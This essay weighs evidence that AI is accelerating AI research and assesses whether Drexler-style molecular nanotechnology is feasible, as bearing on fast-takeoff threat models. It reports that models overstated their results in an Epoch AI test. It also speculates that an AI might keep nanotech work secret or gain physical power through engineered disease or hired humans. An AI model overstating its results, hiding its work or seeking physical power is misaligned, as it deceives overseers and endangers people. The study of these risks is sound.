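Most of the figures companies publish describe how much of the work AI does. Anthropic says that Claude does 26% of its internal research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, by itself. According to The Decoder, the number of tokens generated per OpenAI researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

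If AI did 26% of the research instantly and gave no help with the other 74%, the research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because people also use AI in the work they still direct closely, or smaller, because supervising and correcting AI takes time. Once AI makes a task easy, people also give it jobs they would never have bothered to do themselves, which raises its share of the work but hardly speeds up research.

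Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. He says he could be wrong if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, if much of the extra code is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code, or if researchers simply enjoy producing it.

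Large gains on a single task can mislead in the same way. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If Anthropic's main training runs had become 52 times as efficient, its models' capability scores would have risen sharply. Engineers had presumably already optimized the code for those runs, so the test shows that AI has become very good at this kind of work, but not how much further it could speed up the main runs. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody had audited these figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

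The share of work that AI does may still help predict when a bigger acceleration could begin. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the last parts of the job will be as easy to automate as the first, but AI has done badly when tested on those last parts.

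### Tests of AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

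The comparison is hard for the models because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, out of all the ideas that human researchers had tried. The low scores show that these models couldn't yet replace the people who make the important discoveries. But the models may still be as good as a typical researcher, since most human researchers given the same budget might not have found the method either.

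Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models, got similar results from a contest to improve model training. In earlier experiments its agents had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they spent too long studying other people's submissions, so this time the company cut them off from the internet. The better models chose more useful experiments and interpreted noisy results better, but none produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning techniques resembled something in the literature. Human researchers also make a good deal of progress by recombining known ideas, so the lack of new methods is less significant than it sounds.

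*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on whole research projects instead of a single invention. The team gave agents two questions that human researchers had investigated but not yet published on, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings. The original researchers reviewed both write-ups and rejected them. A second model with different supporting software failed in much the same ways. Mint Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that Kirgis's team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to explain away the failures or exaggerate them.

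Two papers are a very small sample, and leading conferences reject most papers written by humans too. The software around a model can also greatly affect its results. Mint Research describes a separate test in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after a change that let it keep its earlier reasoning instead of losing it after every action. Agents that fail at research might sometimes fail for reasons that engineers could fix quickly.

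METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness with a wider set of tasks. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in its earlier tests. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where the work called for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring such arguments isn't closely related to AI research, but designing tests is part of the daily work at METR and any AI company.

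### How all of this can be true

An AI with poor research judgment can still make good researchers much faster. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the time choosing what to try and interpreting the results, and 90% writing code and running experiments. If AI makes the coding and experiments 20 times as fast but doesn't help with the rest, a 100-hour job takes 14.5 hours, so the researcher works almost seven times as fast. By Cotra's arithmetic, the company's models would then improve about 1.8 times as fast.

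The numbers in this example are invented, but they show why Epoch AI's results don't contradict METR's. Epoch AI gave models the whole job, including the part that people at Anthropic still do. It also tested models from the summer, while Anthropic's staff had been using unreleased ones.

Lambert argued against a fast takeoff using Amdahl's law, which implies that the 10% of the work people still do would limit these researchers to ten times their old speed. Models would then improve about 2.1 times as fast. For models to improve three times as fast, the researchers would have to work 25 times as fast, so AI would have to take over some of the judgment as well. If judgment really is only 10% of the work and AI stays bad at it, Anthropic may already be close to the fastest pace this kind of help can produce.

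The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind is harder to explain. Anthropic may have better models for research or may use them more, or the two companies' indexes may not be comparable. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with some having sped up and others not. Epoch AI's own index provides an outside check, but it covers only public models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One high score isn't enough to tell whether the trend has changed.

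### What the three versions would have predicted

This evidence best fits the version of the takeoff argument based on automated research. If AI labor speeds up AI research, the effect should appear before full automation and grow with each model, as it seems to have done at Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But critics who expect strongly diminishing returns can accept a doubling too. Lambert and Naam both said that AI was already helping, and on their view the gain should level off as the remaining work gets harder to automate.

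Byrnes would have expected language models to do well at engineering and badly at inventing new methods, as they did in the controlled tests, but not to double the pace of an AI company's progress. His own argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on whether they do, because it relies on an algorithm nobody has found.

The evidence barely tests Yudkowsky's version of the argument. In his version, takeoff starts when the returns on self-improvement cross a threshold, and a company's research pace could double before that. A long period at a steady two or three times the old pace would count against his view, because he thought recursive self-improvement was very unlikely to produce a smooth, manageable rise.

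METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over the period since October 2025, so it can't show which of these views is right. The pace might have doubled that autumn and stayed there, or it might have climbed from 1.2 to 2.6 over the year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If the pace instead stays at 1.9, the next year would bring only about as much progress as the last. If Anthropic published the index for its internal models every three months, outsiders could begin to tell whether the pace is constant or rising.

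Even a curve wouldn't show that the self-improvement loop could sustain itself, because the supply of chips is also growing. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. To isolate what software contributes, METR would need to publish the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted, and to get the same access at DeepMind and OpenAI. If progress sped up at all three companies without faster growth in compute, it would be hard to attribute the speedup to one company's tests or a single good year.

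Epoch AI's experiment could also show whether AI is acquiring the judgment it lacks. Researchers would need to repeat it for each new model, using several methods that people had invented but kept secret, and give some human teams the same budget. If models began to match those teams while Anthropic's pace rose above three times its old rate, AI would probably be supplying ideas as well as labor. If the models kept failing and the pace stayed near twice the old rate, the critics' prediction of a limited gain would look right.

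## Whether molecular nanotechnology is feasible

Even very fast AI research would not change the physical world immediately, because factories, power plants and clinical trials take time. Molecular nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom, could remove much of that delay. Yudkowsky expected an AI that was already superhuman to use it to gain physical power within days. Nanotechnology could also supply better computers, which would keep a takeoff going after the gains from software ran out.

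### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology for general readers in 1986 and worked out a detailed engineering design in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed factories full of tiny, stiff, diamond-like machines working in a vacuum. Conveyors would carry reactive molecules to mechanical arms, and each arm would press its molecule against a chosen spot on the product until the two bonded. Larger machines would then join the resulting pieces. In this method, which Drexler called mechanosynthesis, the arm's position determines what reacts, whereas chemists usually let molecules collide at random and rely on some being more reactive than others.

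The arms have to be stiff because heat makes everything shake. A tool with stiffness s at temperature T typically strays from its target by

x = √(kT/s)

At room temperature, thermal vibration moves a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter by about 0.02 nanometers, an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. A tool a hundred times softer would move by about 0.2 nanometers, more than the length of that bond, so it would often hit the wrong atom.

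One of Drexler's arms, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe along with his other designs, has about 4 million atoms and 49 parts. He calculated that it might make one error in 10^15 operations. His smallest complete assembler has about 20 million atoms and could tolerate an error rate as high as one in 10^8. Open Philanthropy lists the performance he claimed for the mature technology, and some of it looks more surprising next to familiar things:

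| What Drexler claimed | His figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for each device | More than 10^6 | A bacterium's ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second to a protein |
| Time for production systems to double | Less than 2.8 hours | 20 minutes for the bacterium *E. coli* with plenty of food |
| Computing per watt | 10^16 instructions a second | 4.5 × 10^12 8-bit operations a second for a B200 chip |
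| Tensile strength | More than 5 × 10^10 pascals | About 2 × 10^9 pascals for strong steel wire |

At a million atoms a second, one device could place the 20 million atoms of the small assembler in 20 seconds. But *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that it would need more than a billion years to build a gram of anything. Making a kilogram in an hour would take about 10^16 devices working at once, and the only plausible way to get so many is for factories to build more factories. This replication is the step that would make a clever AI physically powerful within days. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every 2.8 hours would grow to about 25 million tonnes in four days, if it had enough raw material and energy and could get rid of the heat.

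### Smalley's objections

In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote that nanoscale robots would "never" arrive. He argued that to steer a reaction, a robot would have to control every atom near the reaction site. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too "fat" for enough of them to fit. He argued that the fingers would also be "sticky", because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

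Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In their exchange of letters, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he explained that an arm would hold a whole reactive molecule. Its atoms would stay bonded to each other, so they wouldn't have to be held separately. Smalley answered that precise chemistry would then need something like an enzyme, the kind of protein that speeds up reactions in cells. He said that enzymes need water and that chemistry in water can't produce silicon crystals or steel. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but wrote that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would ever work reliably this way.

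Smalley's argument that molecular nanotechnology is impossible is weak. The physicist Richard Jones, another skeptic, who expects Drexler's program to be much harder than its supporters think, gave one of the better explanations why in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* He wrote that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary chemistry. The atoms in a flask mostly follow the easiest route from one stable arrangement to another without anyone guiding them, and fixing one of the molecules in place leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong. A commenter added that chemists had spent two decades studying enzymes that work without water. Smalley's doubt about the number of usable reactions is harder to dismiss, because it takes experiments to find out how many there are.

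### What the 2006 review could and could not calculate

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council examined molecular-scale manufacturing in a chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee did not doubt that molecules can assemble themselves, as they do in a crystal. But simple self-assembly can't correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal error grows with the number of parts, and beyond some level of complexity almost nothing is assembled correctly.

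Drexler's factories were harder to judge. The committee accepted that his arguments used established science and that people could calculate how such machines would perform in theory. But it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions that real machines would carry out, or their error rates, speed or energy efficiency. Few of the key ideas had been tested in experiments. A calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and building Drexler's structures required tools that didn't exist.

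The review neither rejected nor endorsed molecular nanotechnology, though it is sometimes cited as doing one or the other. Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. The committee recommended funding experiments to test them.

### Whether machines could outdo cells

Cannell grants that nanotechnology can exist, because cells are an example of it, but he argues that machines can't be much better than cells. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he says that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the least possible energy, and that energy is the main constraint on anything that copies itself.

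There is some support for this in a formula that the physicist Jeremy England published in 2013. Suppose something makes copies of itself at rate g, and each copy falls apart into its raw materials at rate δ. Let Q be the heat it gives off for each copy and ΔS the change in entropy as raw materials become a copy. Then

Q/T + ΔS ≥ k ln(g/δ)

A replicator that grows faster or lasts longer has to give off more heat. England estimated that *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, gives off less than six times the minimum heat for a replicator with its growth rate and durability. By that estimate, no machine with the same growth rate and durability could give off less than a tenth as much heat as *E. coli*.

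But the formula is about heat and hardly restricts how fast a replicator can copy itself. Copying a thousand times as fast raises the right-hand side by only k ln 1,000, or about 7k. The formula also doesn't cover how well a replicator collects energy. Most crops store 1 or 2% of the sunlight that reaches them, while ordinary solar panels convert more than 20%.

More importantly, Drexler's case doesn't depend on his factories copying themselves faster than bacteria do. By his own figures, they would double several times more slowly than well-fed *E. coli*. Their advantage would be in what they make. No bacterium produces computer chips or anything as strong as diamond, and people might gladly use a lot of energy to get those things. One commenter on *grey goo is unlikely* compared this to newer chip factories, which use more energy and material per transistor but are worth it because the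 transistors work better.

The chemistry blogger bhauth wrote that post in 2023 against a more specific idea, microscopic machines that would operate in the open and outcompete natural life. Some of the objections are strong. Without water inside, the parts of such a machine would stick together, because surfaces attract each other much more strongly at that scale. If it had a vacuum inside, it would have to pump out every molecule that leaked in. A machine with a diamond shell would have trouble growing, because there is no known way to take diamond apart at low temperature. Placing atoms precisely takes a rigid tool, but bhauth argues that controlling chemical reactions takes a flexible one, because enzymes have to change shape to grip one molecule and release another.

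Yudkowsky's scenario of diamond-like bacteria that live on sunlight and air runs into nearly all of these problems. A factory in a sealed box avoids several because it can have one large vacuum pump, purified ingredients and electric power from outside. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that his factories would contain no roaming robots. The objection about flexible tools, if correct, would still apply to such a factory. Thomas Kwa replied in the comments that researchers had already simulated tools for building diamond that look nothing like enzymes, and bhauth answered that the ingredients for such tools would be too reactive to make inside a cell-like machine. A factory could avoid that problem by buying the ingredients from a chemical plant.

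### What people have built

Scientists have moved single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM began arranging xenon atoms to spell the company's name. They used a scanning tunneling microscope, which holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons jump across the gap. The xenon atoms only rested on the surface, at a temperature near absolute zero. Making strong chemical bonds by positioning alone took much longer. In a 2000 experiment that Jones discusses, researchers joined two molecules with a microscope tip, but they had to inject electrons as well as push.

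CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has since come much closer to what Drexler described. Its researchers, who include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. They scatter upright molecules over one surface and move a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule acts as a tip, first for imaging the chip and then for changing it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how the researchers used a molecule to pull a chosen hydrogen atom off the chip.

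The next step was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues did this in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), using a molecule with three legs, a small diamond-like cage and a pair of carbon atoms on top. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip so the carbon had a place to bond. Then they switched off the voltage and moved the chip toward the molecule in steps of 50 picometers (0.05 nanometers) until the carbon bonded to it. When they pulled the chip back, the bond between the carbon and the cage broke, and the pair stayed on the chip.

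This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also put one pair on top of another to make a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. Their largest pattern was an X made from nine pairs. Success rates for the four kinds of step ranged from 84% to 97%, over 351 attempts in total, so for these reactions Smalley was wrong that the result would usually be unwanted.

The company's other experiments show how much the design of the tool matters. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried to leave carbon on bare silicon, but succeeded only 54% of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened its grip. The new version pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to cut out shapes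 about ten atoms in size, and could also remove a stray atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

These are the best demonstrations of mechanosynthesis so far, but they are still very far from a factory. At a 93% success rate per step, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Drexler's smallest assembler needs an error rate about seven million times lower than that 7% failure rate. Even 163 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. The researchers also had to take an image after every small approach, and each molecule could donate its carbon only once. Even at one minute per placement, which would be fast for this kind of work, the process would be 60 million times slower than Drexler's devices.

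Molecular machines can also be built from softer materials, an approach Drexler prefers as a starting point. DNA origami folds long strands of DNA into planned shapes, and because the strands assemble themselves, a single test tube can hold billions of copies. In 2022, a group in Munich used it to build a rotary motor that an alternating electric field could turn up to 250 times a minute, or about four times a second. The natural motor in ATP synthase can turn more than a hundred times a second. These structures are wet and flexible, though, and Jones told Open Philanthropy that he doubted they could lead to the hard, dry machines in *Nanosystems*.

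### How far design can replace experiment

A superhuman AI might skip much of this slow laboratory work by calculating what would happen. The laws that govern atoms are well known, so in principle it could design a machine entirely on a computer. Protein design is the best test of this idea because AI has made more progress there than in any other kind of molecular engineering.

In 2022, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had to test at least 15,000 designs per target to find proteins that would bind to it, and fewer than 1% worked. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. For each of the five targets, some designs showed evidence of binding. About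 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

With a success rate of 11%, testing 20 designs gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. A single round of experiments can therefore replace what was once a huge search. The experiments are still necessary, because if a machine needed ten new parts and its designer tested none of them first, the chance that all ten would work at that rate would be about one in four billion. Binding is also easier than moving, catalyzing a reaction or fitting into a larger machine.

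The success with proteins depended on decades of experiments too. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection, since the published attempts number only in the hundreds or low thousands. An AI would have to rely much more on calculation from basic physics.

Such calculations worked for CBN in one case and were little help in another. Blue and colleagues predicted from bond strengths that swapping germanium for carbon would stop the tool from losing its carbon pair, and it did. Cowie and colleagues compared the two bonds that might break as they pulled the tool away, and calculated strengths of 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts. Chemists usually consider an error of 0.04 electronvolts excellent, so a gap of 0.06 is barely enough to tell which bond is weaker, and the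 bond that broke was the one calculated to be slightly stronger. A simulation of the whole motion did give the right outcome. A better AI could run more such simulations and find more accurate methods, but it would also need to know about defects in the real surface and the different ways a molecule's legs can land on it, which people learn by observation.

I therefore expect AI to greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but not to eliminate them. As with training runs, speed depends on how many have to happen one after another. Two hundred week-long rounds of building and testing would take almost four years, no matter how fast the AI thinks in between. More laboratories help only with experiments that don't depend on one another's results.

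### Feasible is not the same as soon

Most of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. They disagreed much more about timing. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who studied the technology's risks, thought a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade with a lot of funding and agreement on the approach. The other three expected it to take longer. The 2006 committee estimated that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, industry would be patterning single atoms in about 40 years.

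All of these estimates assume human researchers. AI that did the design work could shorten the timelines considerably, but the early part of the program would still be limited by the speed of today's microscopes. The first good assembler would remove that limit, because it could build the equipment for the next one. Progress could therefore plausibly be slow for several years, or perhaps for months with an excellent AI and many laboratories, and then become very rapid. The interviewees thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss dangerous capabilities approaching, unless the work was secret. If an AI were running the program, it might well keep the work secret.

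### Whether a fast takeoff needs nanotechnology

A takeoff that relies on better software for existing chips doesn't need nanotechnology. If the AI does need more hardware, the main benefit of nanotechnology might be the number of computers it could produce, using factories that copy themselves in hours. The efficiency of those computers would matter less, because the efficiency that Drexler claimed isn't far above the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for conventional chips.

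An AI could also gain physical power without nanotechnology. Cannell and bhauth think engineered diseases are a more realistic danger, although Cannell expects humanity to be hard to wipe out that way. An AI could also earn money, hire people and place orders with existing companies. Unlike nanotechnology, these methods would leave the AI dependent on humans. If a disease killed most of the people who run power stations and chip factories, the AI's own computers would stop working soon afterward.

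To do without people, an AI limited to ordinary technology would need a very large number of robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. Reaching about a billion would take eight doublings, which would take eight years if robot factories could double the number every year, but less than a day at Drexler's rate. So whether nanotechnology is feasible has little effect on how soon AI surpasses us, but it could enormously change how long AI still needs us after that.

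### Demonstrations that would settle it

The cheapest useful experiment would be to repeat CBN's carbon placements at room temperature, the temperature at which Drexler's arms are supposed to work. Heat shakes a tool only about twice as far at room temperature as at 77 kelvin, but unwanted reactions become far more common. If a stiffer or better-designed tool kept the error rate below one in ten thousand, that would largely answer Smalley's main worry for that reaction. Extending the result to other reactions would require the same test with other elements and with diamond instead of silicon.

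Researchers would then need to build a solid block of a few thousand atoms, including its interior, and find and repair mistakes along the way. They would also need a reloadable tool, since a factory can't discard a tool after placing each atom. If errors became much more frequent as the block grew, or if repairs introduced as many faults as they removed, that would be good evidence that Smalley's list is short.

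Researchers would decisively demonstrate that molecular nanotechnology is feasible if they used mechanosynthesis to build a molecular arm that could place atoms accurately enough to make one of its own parts. No one has built such an arm. Its speed would matter almost as much as its accuracy, because an arm that took a year to copy itself would prove Drexler right about the physics but be too slow to be useful to an AI during a fast takeoff.
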